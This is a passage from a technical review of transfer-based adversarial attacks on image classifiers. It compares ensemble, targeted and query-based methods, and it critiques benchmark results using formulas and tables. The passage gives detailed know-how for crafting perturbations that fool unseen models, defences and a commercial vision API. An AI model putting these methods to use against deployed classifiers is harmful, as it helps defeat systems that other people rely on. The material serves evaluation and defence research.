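| Probabilities | 0.79 | 90% | 10% |
| Logits | 1.46 | 50% | 50% |
| Losses | 2.36 | 9% | 91% |

An attack that averages losses works mostly on the surrogate that is already fooled, because that surrogate's loss can keep growing. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) averages logits in its baseline because earlier work had found this better than averaging losses or predicted probabilities. The strength of a "plain averaging" baseline therefore depends on what is averaged.

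### Four attempts to improve on it

**SVRE** (stochastic variance reduced ensemble) is Xiong and colleagues' own method. They argue that the surrogates' gradients differ so much that an average overfits to the particular ensemble. At each step, SVRE first computes the average gradient g_ens at the current image x_t. It then makes a series of trial moves, choosing one surrogate k at random each time and using the gradient

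$$\tilde g_m = \nabla J_k(\tilde x_m) - \big(\nabla J_k(x_t) - g_{\text{ens}}\big)$$

where J_k is the surrogate's loss and x̃_m is the trial image. The term in brackets is the amount by which surrogate k differed from the average at the start, so subtracting it removes much of that surrogate's peculiarity. After the last trial move, the attack discards the trial image and updates x_t with the accumulated gradients. With four surrogates and the usual 16 trial moves, SVRE computes 36 gradients per step, nine times as many as plain averaging.

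**AdaEA** gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients already transfer within the ensemble. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, take a trial step along surrogate i's gradient and measure the loss s_{k,i} that this causes on each other surrogate k. They compare it with s_{k,k}, the loss from a step along k's own gradient:

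$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}$$

AdaEA sets β to 10, which makes the weights sensitive to small differences in the average loss ratios. If three surrogates have ratios of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. AdaEA also has a filter that sets the gradient to zero at pixels where the surrogates strongly disagree about the direction of change.

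**CWA** (common weakness attack), from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), extends the search for flat regions to several models. It looks for an image that is close to a flat peak of every surrogate's loss. It favours flat peaks by computing gradients at a slightly weakened image, much as RAP does. To get close to every surrogate's peak, it steps along one surrogate's gradient after another instead of adding up gradients from a single point. For two surrogates with gradients g₁ and g₂ and a small step β,

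$$g_1(x) + g_2(x+\beta g_1) \approx g_1 + g_2 + \beta H_2\, g_1$$

where H₂ contains the second derivatives of the second surrogate's loss. Averaged over both possible orders, the extra term is (β/2)∇(g₁·g₂), which pushes the image towards places where the two gradients agree. CWA scales each gradient to the same length so that only its direction counts.

**SMER**, from *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024), also alters the image using one surrogate at a time. It uses reinforcement learning to choose weights that raise the attack's loss.

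### A tie in the TransferAttack benchmark

Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, usually with momentum as the back-end. Their published averages cover 13 models, including these four surrogates, so the last column below covers only the other nine.

| Attack | Published average | Four surrogates | Four transformers | Five defences | Nine models other than the surrogates |
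|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.8% | 99.7% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 99.6% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 99.6% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 96.0% | 55.3% | 48.7% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 96.8% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

Three of the four newer methods in Wang and colleagues' results score below plain averaging. The fourth, AdaEA, leads it by only 0.4 points on the nine relevant models. Nearly all of that lead comes from one defence, HGD, where AdaEA fools the classifier on 33 more images out of 1,000. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that all four newer methods outperform it.

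Extra computation doesn't give the newer methods an advantage over plain averaging either. SVRE scored slightly lower than plain averaging even though it computed nine times as many gradients, assuming the benchmark kept SVRE's usual settings.

The correction matters most for SMER, whose deficit shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5. SMER succeeds less often against its own surrogates, which lowers its published average but doesn't make it much worse at transfer. It leads by 0.9 points on the transformers.

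CWA's result is harder to interpret. It fools ResNet-50, one of its four surrogates, only 87.1% of the time, but fools the other three almost every time. An attack designed to find a weakness common to all its surrogates should do better. If the benchmark ran through the surrogates in the order in which it lists them, ResNet-50 came first, and the later steps may have made the attack less effective against it. A poorly chosen step size could have the same effect, so CWA's nine-point deficit may be due as much to the settings as to the idea behind the attack.

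Using four surrogates matters far more than how the attack combines them. On the same nine models, the momentum attack succeeds 27.7% of the time with ResNet-50 alone and 52.2% with the plain average of four surrogates, which takes four times as many gradients per step. But a good image transformation can achieve more with one surrogate. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, averages 64.4% on these models with ResNet-50 alone and its usual 20 transformed copies of the image.

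### Ghost, LGV and MBA probably used one surrogate

The benchmark's ensemble comparison also includes three attacks that make many versions of a model. Ghost Networks makes them without training, by randomly switching off parts of the network and altering the strength of its shortcuts. LGV and MBA make them by training the model further, as described earlier.

Ghost, LGV and MBA most likely used only ResNet-50, although Wang and colleagues state that every attack in the comparison used all four surrogates. Ghost fools VGG-16 77.4% of the time, MobileNet-v2 70.6% and Inception-v3 51.6%. LGV reaches only 80.6% on Inception-v3. The five attacks in the table above all reach at least 95% on these three models. MBA's scores are high enough to be consistent with using one surrogate or four, but Wang and colleagues describe it as sampling versions of "the surrogate model". The LGV code in Torchattacks,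 a separate library, also starts from a single model.

Ghost's published average of 43.9% should be compared with the 38.3% for momentum on ResNet-50, not with the 66.8% for plain averaging. On the 12 models other than ResNet-50, Ghost beats momentum by an average of 6.1 points. It does better on 11 of them. The exception is Swin, where a drop from 28.1% to 9.9% looks like an error.

MBA averages 63.0% on the nine models outside the four-network ensemble, 10.8 points more than plain averaging of those four networks. Many retrained versions of one network may therefore make a better ensemble than a few unrelated networks, though the attacker must do the fine-tuning first. LGV averages 44.4%, which is below plain averaging.

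### What the original papers can say in reply

SVRE's original experiments resemble the benchmark in their perturbation budget (16/255), number of steps (ten) and surrogates (three or four convolutional networks). Xiong and colleagues tested SVRE on progressively stronger back-ends. In the table, the ordinary victim is whichever of four networks the attacker left out of the ensemble.

| Back-end | Ordinary victim, plain averaging | Ordinary victim, SVRE | Nine defences, plain averaging | Nine defences, SVRE |
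|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 62.8% | 79.0% | 29.4% | 40.4% |
| Momentum | 84.1% | 93.6% | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| DI and TI | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| DI, TI and SI | 97.1% | 98.4% | 89.8% | 93.6% |

SVRE's gain on ordinary victims shrinks from 16.2 points to 1.3, partly because little room for improvement remains. On the defences, it still gains 9.1 points with DI and TI, so SVRE can also help stronger attacks.

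The TransferAttack benchmark also includes three of those defences, HGD, RS and NRP. With momentum, SVRE originally gained only 2.8, 2.2 and 1.2 points on them, so the benchmark's changes of −4.4, −0.3 and +1.4 are less of a reversal than the averages suggest. Most of SVRE's original gain on the defences came from other defences, such as JPEG compression, where it gained 13 points. The ordinary victims were also closely related to the surrogates, since three of the four networks belong to the Inception family.

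Xiong and colleagues checked whether extra computation explains the gain. They ran plain averaging with momentum for more steps, up to 360 gradients in total, and its success fell. But momentum attacks tend to overfit after about ten steps, so adding steps is a poor way to use the extra gradients. A matched baseline would keep ten steps and average the gradients from nine altered copies of the image on each surrogate.

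The stronger reply comes from AdaEA, which Chen and colleagues designed for ensembles that mix convolutional networks with transformers. Their usual surrogates are ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and two small transformers, attacked with plain I-FGSM for 20 steps at a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the gain over plain averaging depends heavily on the mix:

| Surrogates | Convolutional victims, plain averaging | Convolutional victims, AdaEA | Transformer victims, plain averaging | Transformer victims, AdaEA |
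|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional | 50.9% | 56.8% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Two of each | 31.6% | 42.9% | 24.4% | 51.0% |
| Three transformers | 36.7% | 36.5% | 69.8% | 72.7% |

AdaEA more than doubles the success rate on transformers when the ensemble is mixed, but helps much less when the ensemble isn't. The benchmark used only convolutional surrogates, so it tested AdaEA in the setting where it helps least. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* similarly claims that SMER's advantage is greatest when the models differ.

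AdaEA's large gains are on CIFAR-10. With the same mix of surrogates on ImageNet, it raised average success from 46.4% to 49.4%, and almost all of that gain came from transformer victim models. On ResNet-50 it gained 0.2 points.

The adaptive weights also don't account for most of AdaEA's gain over plain averaging. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, plain averaging scored 27.3%. Adding only the filter, which ignores pixels where the surrogates disagree, raised this to 42.4%, and adding the weights as well brought it to 44.8%. The filter keeps equal weights, so this result only weakly supports the idea that equal weighting is the problem.

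Chen and colleagues' comparison with SVRE has its own weakness. With momentum on CIFAR-10, they found SVRE 14 points worse than plain averaging, whereas Xiong and colleagues had found it nine points better on ImageNet. Chen's group gives SVRE's default as four trial moves, but Xiong's group used four per surrogate, or 16 for a four-model ensemble like this one. Using fewer moves should reduce SVRE's advantage, but it doesn't obviously explain such a large loss.

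A later attack, *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), changes the surrogates as well as how it weights them. It randomly drops attention heads, rescales attention scores and mixes features inside each transformer, then optimises the strength of these changes. The paper reports a substantial lead over existing methods, but the attack also enlarges the step size, so comparing complete attacks doesn't show how much the weighting contributes.

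### Does querying the victim help?

Other attacks adjust the ensemble using feedback from the victim model. The attacker makes an image on the surrogates, sends it to the victim, changes the surrogates' weights or other settings based on the output, and tries again. One example is BASES, from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022). Querying the victim raises the success rate but risks detection.

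In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier tests made such methods look better than they are. The original papers chose their own surrogates, mostly tested undefended victims, and didn't establish whether the query feedback was necessary. The number of surrogates also varied across the eight query-based attacks *TransferBench* examines: three for SubSpace, Hybrid and DSA; four for SimbaODS, GFCS and GAA; ten for DSWEA; and 20 for BASES.

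TransferBench covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same limit on queries for every attack. There are three kinds of setting:

- **Homogeneous:** the surrogates belong to the same family of architectures as the victim.
- **Heterogeneous:** they come from different families.
- **Robust:** the surrogates and victim are related, but the victim is hardened against attack.

The baselines include plain averaging and other attacks that don't use the victim model's outputs to refine the image. They beat the existing query-based methods in all three kinds of setting. Refining the ensemble brought little or no benefit, and Brau and colleagues report that attackers did better when they queried the victim only to check whether an image had worked.

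Checking whether each attempt worked can help even if the attacker learns nothing else from the answers, because it allows several attempts. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. Real attempts on the same image are far from independent, so the benefit is smaller. Even so, a query attack whose success is measured within ten queries needs a baseline that also gets ten tries.

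The choice of surrogates mattered more than the algorithm. Success was high when the surrogates resembled the victim and fell sharply when they came from other families. In AdaEA's own experiments, plain averaging over three transformers fooled ViT-B and DeiT-B 55% of the time on average, compared with 46% for AdaEA with two transformers and two convolutional networks. An attacker who can guess the victim's architecture may therefore gain more from choosing similar surrogates than from combining them better.

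## Did the gains in targeted transfer survive?

Some of the gains in targeted transfer survived. The logit loss, a simple change to the basic attack, kept its lead over more elaborate losses when researchers ran every attack for hundreds of steps. Three later targeted attacks, CFM, Everywhere and M3D, score much higher in the TransferAttack benchmark. But L2T, an image transformation designed for untargeted attacks, beats all three, and almost every method fails against an adversarially trained model.

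### Why one chosen label is harder

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if it produces any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) treats an untargeted attack as a targeted one aimed at whichever label is easiest. When Wang and colleagues averaged several surrogates, the untargeted images fooled four transformers 54.4% of the time. The targeted images produced the chosen label 0.6% of the time, even though the attack ran for 300 steps instead of ten.

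Many perturbation directions, including some random ones, lead away from the correct label, but few lead to a particular wrong label. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, let targeted perturbations grow without limit and found that the perturbations came to resemble the target class. They infer that targeted transfer depends on features that people would also recognise, while an untargeted attack can exploit brittle patterns.

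In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe another obstacle, which is that models rely on different parts of the image to detect the target. An attack on VGG-16 might add traces of a marmoset near the bottom of a picture, while ResNet-50 relies on the lower right to detect one. In their test on 200 images, the region VGG-16 relied on covered only 38% of the region ResNet-50 relied on.

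### Cross-entropy, Po+Trip and the logit loss

A targeted attack lowers a loss for the target label t instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Write z_j for the surrogate's logit for label j and p_t for the probability it gives to the target. The usual cross-entropy loss and its derivative are

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t$$

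The logit loss drops the second term:

$$L_{\text{Logit}} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{Logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

| Target probability on the surrogate | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy derivative | Logit-loss derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −1 |

Between these two points the cross-entropy derivative shrinks by a factor of 50. The loss can also barely decrease further, although every other model may still be far from classifying the image as the target. The logit loss has no lower bound, so the attack keeps raising the target's logit.

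This explanation has a gap, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. The full cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla L_{CE} = -(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{j\neq t} q_j \nabla z_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

and the sign function removes the shrinking factor (1 − p_t). Momentum removes it too if the attack divides each gradient by its size, as the standard formula does. The algorithm that Zeng and colleagues print leaves out this division. In that version, a gradient computed at p = 0.5 can outweigh dozens computed at p = 0.99, and the attack carries on in its old direction. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, which appeared in 2020, describes a similar problem.

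The terms in the brackets also differ from the logit loss. Cross-entropy lowers the logits of competing classes too, and these may compete with the target only on the surrogate. Zhao, Liu and Larson tested the C&W loss, which raises the target's logit relative to the highest other logit. It transferred consistently worse than the logit loss, even in a version without the usual cap on that margin. The gradient of that version doesn't shrink as p_t rises, so the gradient's direction probably matters as well as its size.

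Po+Trip, the method in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, tries to make the gradient grow. It replaces cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance

$$d(u,v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right)$$

where u holds the surrogate's normalised logits and v marks the target label. The point v lies just inside the edge of a ball in which distances stretch towards the edge, so the gradient gets larger as the attack approaches it. A second term, the triplet loss, pushes the image away from its original label. Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that the growing gradients make the attack overshoot. With sign updates of a fixed size, that could happen only through the momentum total.

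### What happened after 20 steps

Earlier targeted attacks typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer, as untargeted ones did. Zhao, Liu and Larson ran attacks with each of the three losses for up to 300 steps, always with momentum, DI and TI, on 1,000 images at a budget of 16/255. They used four networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3), each as a surrogate for attacking the other three. The table averages the success rates over these 12 pairs.

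| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| Po+Trip | 5.9% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Logit | 8.3% | 19.7% | 22.7% |

On average, the losses are within 2.4 points of one another at 20 steps, but at 300 steps the logit loss succeeds more than twice as often as either alternative. Its success rate varies widely between model pairs, reaching 72.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 but only 2.9% from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit attack five times using the same code, and its averages at 300 steps were within about two points of the originals.

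Stopping early could also reverse a ranking. With an ensemble of surrogates similar to the victim, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but lost by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100. The logit loss scored 88.1% at that point, almost the same as cross-entropy, because the test had become too easy to show a difference between them.

Easy target labels hide differences too. Zhao, Liu and Larson ranked the labels by how likely the classifier found them for the original image, then aimed at labels further and further down the list:

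| Loss | 2nd label | 10th | 200th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 25.1% |
| Po+Trip | 82.6% | 77.6% | 58.4% | 38.2% |
| Logit | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy is the best loss for the easiest target and the worst for all the others.

Extra steps help only if the attack also varies the image. DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while TI or momentum alone made little difference. DI's random changes make it harder for a long attack to overfit a single view, whereas TI applied the same blur at every step in this test. In TransferAttackEval's one check of targeted attacks, Zhao and colleagues found that MI and NI never reached 3% and got worse with more steps, while PI reached 9.4%.

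The old limit saved little time. Three hundred steps took about three seconds per image on a 2016-era graphics card.

### The logit loss against trained generators

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021), which introduced the generator-based attack TTP, called generators far superior to attacks that work on one image at a time. The final version of *On Success and Simplicity* tested that claim by comparing TTP with a fully converged logit attack. Both methods used either ResNet-50 or four ResNets of different depths.

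| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121, one surrogate | VGG-16, one surrogate | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16/255 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8/255 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8/255 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

TTP still beats the logit loss by four to six points with one surrogate at the larger budget. It loses clearly with four surrogates, and at the smaller budget it loses or ties. The claim of far superior transfer therefore depended on comparing TTP with weak attacks.

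Zhao, Liu and Larson also sent 100 altered images to Google Cloud Vision. The service returned the target label, or one close in meaning, with high confidence for 18% of the logit images, 8% of the Po+Trip images and 7% of the cross-entropy images. The logit loss had no advantage over cross-entropy in untargeted transfer, where both succeeded on 51% of images.

### CFM, Everywhere and M3D

*Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes **CFM** (clean feature mixup), which stores the features of unaltered images. During the attack, it randomly mixes them into the outputs of the surrogate's convolutional and fully connected layers. The perturbation then has to produce the target label despite competing features from other images.

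**Everywhere** responds to the problem of models looking in different places. At each step it does the following:

1. Divide the image into 16 blocks and choose nine at random.
2. Make nine new images, each showing one block on a plain background.
3. Attack these nine and the full image together, all towards the same target.

The attack is thus meant to plant the target in every part of the image. In Zeng and colleagues' test, the share of ResNet-50's region covered by VGG-16's rose from 38% to 65%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding Everywhere raised average success over four victims from 21.1% to 36.8% for cross-entropy, from 38.6% to 49.7% for the logit loss, and from 60.9% to 69.8% for CFM. But Everywhere processes ten images per step to the logit attack's one, so a matched baseline would average over ten randomly resized copies of the full image.

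*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) introduces **M3D**, which trains a generator against two surrogate models. It trains the surrogates to differ as much as possible in their outputs on the generator's images, and the generator to make both classify those images as the target. An image that fools two such different models should be more likely to fool a third.

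### Purpose-built attacks in the TransferAttack benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran their targeted tests for 300 steps at a budget of 16/255. Their published average again includes the surrogate, so the table also gives each attack's average over the seven ordinary victim models.

| Attack | Designed for | Published average | Seven ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
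| Po+Trip | Targeted | 11.6% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Logit | Targeted | 14.8% | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| BSR | Untargeted | 23.6% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| DeCoWA | Untargeted | 23.8% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| TTP | Targeted | 29.9% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| CFM | Targeted | 37.7% | 47.6% | 0.2% |
| OPS | Untargeted | 37.7% | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Everywhere | Targeted | 41.3% | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| M3D | Targeted | 46.8% | 61.9% | 0.2% |
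| L2T | Untargeted | 56.6% | 77.6% | 0.2% |

The logit attack again succeeds more than twice as often as Po+Trip on ordinary victim models. The gap looks small in the published averages because they include the surrogate, where Po+Trip always succeeds and the logit attack succeeds only 57.2% of the time.

That 57.2% is strangely low for an attack that raises one of the surrogate's own logits for 300 steps. The logit attack also reaches only 22.8% on VGG-16, compared with 62.7% in the 2020 study. The benchmark may therefore have used a poor configuration, which would exaggerate the gains of later methods. CFM beats the logit loss by a factor of 3.3 in the benchmark and 1.6 in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, so it is better, but by an uncertain amount.

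The ranking of CFM and Everywhere is also uncertain. Everywhere has to be combined with another attack, and in Zeng and colleagues' results, CFM alone beats Everywhere combined with the logit loss. If the benchmark combined Everywhere with CFM, that would explain Everywhere's small lead over CFM.

Wang and colleagues' scores don't support their claim that image transformations made for targeted attacks generally outperform those made for untargeted ones. Of the four targeted transformations they tested, only Everywhere beats the untargeted BSR and DeCoWA. L2T, also untargeted, beats Everywhere on 10 of the 12 models other than the surrogate and ties with it on the other two.

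L2T may lead partly because it uses more computation. With its usual settings, it computes up to 67,500 gradients per image over 300 steps, compared with 3,000 for Everywhere. But more gradients don't guarantee a better result, since BSR normally computes twice as many as Everywhere and scores half as high.

The evidence for purpose-built methods is stronger for loss functions. BFA, the best feature attack in the untargeted tests, averaged 68.9% on the 12 models in those tests but only 2.5% in the targeted test, where all five purpose-built losses beat it. This is probably because BFA works mainly by damaging the features of the original object, which does little to move the classification towards a particular new label.

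Only CFM supports Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the final logits. They count Po+Trip as a feature attack, but it works on logits. FFT, which fine-tunes an adversarial image in feature space, averages 13.3%, below the logit loss.

### Adversarially trained victims and the OPS result

Apart from OPS, no targeted attack in the benchmark succeeds on more than 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained victim. Untargeted attacks scored around 40% on this victim mostly because it misclassifies many images even without an attack, and those errors rarely match the attacker's target label. The targeted tests don't include DRA, the retrained surrogate that did best against this victim in the untargeted tests, so targeted attacks might do better with a more suitable surrogate.

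OPS scores 45.2% on the same victim, which would be remarkable if correct. But it reaches only 19.7% on VGG-16, an undefended network. It averages 47.9% on the five defences and 23.7% on the seven ordinary models, whereas in the untargeted tests it did better on the ordinary models.

The simplest explanation is that the OPS evaluation counted any wrong label as a success against the defences. An error rate of 45.2% would be normal for this victim under an untargeted attack, and the other defence scores would also be plausible. If so, OPS's published average of 37.7% is far too high, and its score on ordinary victims puts it behind BSR and DeCoWA. Someone would need to rerun the attack and count only the chosen label before treating OPS as an exception.

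## Why do rankings change between victims and between benchmarks?

An attack's rank depends on the victim, but often less than researchers suggest. In one large test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, nine attacks kept almost the same order on an old convolutional network and a vision transformer. The order changes much more between some defences, or when a benchmark adds the attacks to a stronger back-end. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

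### Twelve attacks on 18 victims

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu and colleagues ran 12 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The 18 victims are four convolutional networks, seven transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. Spiking networks pass on information as discrete pulses, and these four were converted from ordinary convolutional networks. The dynamic networks first classify a shrunken copy of the image, then examine selected patches at full resolution if confidence is low.

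Four convolutional networks and three transformers also served as surrogates. Six of the attacks used all seven, and the others used only some of them. LinBP, for example, used only ResNet-50.

Yu and colleagues conclude that spiking networks are fragile. PGD images made on the transformer ViT-B/16 fooled a spiking version of ResNet-34 57.3% of the time, but fooled ResNet-50 only 10.2% of the time. However, they chose images that the seven surrogates classify correctly, so the attack may not have caused all of the spiking networks' errors.

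### How much does the order change?

The table gives each attack's success rate with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and its rank in brackets. DyNN-R50/96 is a dynamic network that processes patches 96 pixels wide.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 | DyNN-R50/96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinBP | 91.5% (1) | 9.5% (2) | 17.5% (5) |
| SGM | 85.4% (2) | 13.4% (1) | 19.2% (2) |
| DI | 76.3% (3) | 7.1% (4) | 16.9% (7) |
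| IR | 66.3% (4) | 7.8% (3) | 12.6% (8) |
| MI | 62.0% (5) | 6.2% (5) | 18.0% (4) |
| NI | 61.9% (6) | 5.9% (6) | 18.3% (3) |
| VT with momentum | 56.9% (7) | 5.3% (7) | 17.3% (6) |
| PGD | 40.9% (8) | 2.3% (9) | 7.7% (9) |
| TI | 31.2% (9) | 3.6% (8) | 23.7% (1) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

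$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of attacks and d is the difference between an attack's two ranks. Between VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, six attacks move by one place and three don't move, so the squared differences add up to 6 and ρ is 0.95. Between VGG-16 and DyNN-R50/96, the squared differences add up to 124 and ρ is −0.03.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the ranking of attacks changes with the victim. The ranking does change on the dynamic network, but moving from VGG-16 to ViT-B/16 mainly lowers the attacks' success rates, and none fools ViT-B/16 more than 13.4% of the time. A researcher who tested only on VGG-16 would choose a nearly optimal attack for ViT-B/16 but greatly overestimate its success.

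The correlation of −0.03 also depends heavily on one attack, TI, which moves from last place to first. Without TI, the correlation is 0.38. Yu and colleagues scored the dynamic networks at a confidence threshold of zero, which weakens most attacks but not TI. At that threshold, the network presumably stops after classifying the shrunken copy. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which would remove fine noise but leave the coarser noise that TI's blurring produces. On a similar dynamic network with 128-pixel patches, the correlation with VGG-16 is 0.60.

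Some pairs of attacks change order consistently with the type of victim. LinBP beats SGM on the convolutional and spiking victims but loses to it on all seven transformers. IR beats momentum on the convolutional networks and transformers but loses to it on the spiking and dynamic networks.

The gains from SE and PNA, the two attacks designed for transformers, also vary between victims. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, adding SE to PGD raises success on the spiking VGG-16 from 32.5% to 56.4%, while adding PNA raises it to only 46.0%. On Swin-B, SE lowers PGD's success from 14.0% to 9.6%, although Yu and colleagues write that both methods improve transfer to every victim.

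### Three stricter measures

Yu and colleagues propose three ways to score an attack against all 18 models together:

- **Combined victim:** the attack must fool an ensemble that averages the 18 models' outputs.
- **Victims fooled:** the score is the average number of models that each image fools.
- **All fooled:** an image counts only if it fools every model.

| Surrogate | Attack | Combined victim | Victims fooled, out of 18 | All fooled |
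|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 2.68% | 4.22 | 0.10% |
| ResNet-50 | DI | 14.24% | 7.01 | 0.68% |
| ResNet-50 | LinBP | 13.44% | 8.29 | 0.52% |
| ResNet-50 | SGM | 21.62% | 7.74 | 1.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | PGD | 7.22% | 5.11 | 0.40% |
| ViT-B/16 | MI | 17.80% | 7.65 | 1.52% |
| ViT-B/16 | DI | 36.62% | 9.40 | 5.56% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP fools the most models on average, but SGM does best on the other two measures. An attack can't fool all 18 models at once more often than it fools the hardest one, ViT-L/16, where SGM succeeds 4.8% of the time and LinBP 2.7%.

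The 18 models include the surrogate, which almost every adversarial image fools. Using ViT-B/16 as the surrogate therefore gives an advantage on the strictest measure, because the attack then targets one of the harder victims directly.

DI's score of 5.56% means about 278 images fooled all 18 models, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that no single adversarial image transfers to all popular models. One published score must also be a misprint. For VT with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the paper reports an average of 0.06 models fooled and 1.40% of images fooling all 18, but those images alone would raise the average to at least 0.25.

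These low scores support the paper's claim that tests on convolutional networks overestimate transfer. But fooling every model is much harder than what most attackers need to do. For an attacker who wants to fool one unknown model, the average number of models fooled is more relevant.

### The best surrogate also depends on the test

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* recommends transformers as surrogates. The table shows average victim accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

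| Surrogate | Plain I-FGSM, nine victims | Strong back-end, nine victims | Strong back-end, 15 other victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% | 52.38% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.71% | 58.62% | 69.70% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.32% | 33.64% | 42.48% |
| ViT-B | 90.28% | 32.74% | 42.13% |
| BEiT-B | 89.56% | 33.72% | 42.27% |
| DeiT-B | 90.28% | 36.58% | 48.85% |
| Swin-B | 94.81% | 45.24% | 48.68% |

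ResNet-50 is the best of the ten surrogates for plain I-FGSM. On the strong back-end, it is overtaken by ViT-B, BEiT-B and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows from transformer design. All four transformers beat ResNet-50 on the 15 other victims, though eight of those victims are transformers.

ResNet-50 remains a better surrogate than ViT-B for attacking older convolutional networks. When Li and colleagues added SGM to the strong back-end, VGG-19's accuracy fell to 2.7% on adversarial images made with ResNet-50 and to 28.3% on those made with ViT-B. The order reversed on Swin-B, which was 47.7% accurate on the ResNet-50 images and 23.3% accurate on the ViT-B images.

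The ranking of attack methods changed little between the two sets of victims when Li and colleagues used plain I-FGSM. They tested plain I-FGSM itself and eight feature and backpropagation methods on both sets, and the two rankings by AAA have a correlation of 0.95.

### One attack against two defences

Changing the defence can reorder attacks much more than changing the architecture does. Zhao and colleagues found that CDA, a generator-based attack, succeeds 3.9% of the time against NRP and 62.0% against DiffPure, while pre-gradient momentum (PI) succeeds 93.3% of the time against NRP and 20.4% against DiffPure. Across all the attacks in their results, including PGD and both versions of RFA, the rank correlation between success rates against the two defences is −0.43.

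Zhao and colleagues think that each defence handles only the kind of perturbation it was built for. NRP was trained on coarse, object-like patterns, so it removes CDA's harp-like texture but leaves much of the fine noise that momentum attacks produce. DiffPure adds random noise, which helps it remove fine perturbations, but coarse ones survive.

CDA does far better against NRP in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where it also does worse against DiffPure (32.5%). GAPF, another generator, shows the same conflict over NRP, with about 70% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and 14.3% in Zhao and colleagues' results. The cause is therefore probably how one group set up the defence. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but this conflict weakens the evidence for it.

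Even without such a conflict, which attack ranks first can depend on the mix of victims. In Wang and colleagues' results, DeCoWA leads BSR by 1.0 point on average over the 12 models other than the surrogate. BSR leads by 2.7 points on the seven ordinary models, but DeCoWA leads by 6.2 on the five defences. BSR would therefore rank first on a benchmark with a small enough share of defences.

### What differs between benchmarks

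The table lists the main differences in protocol and their likely effects.

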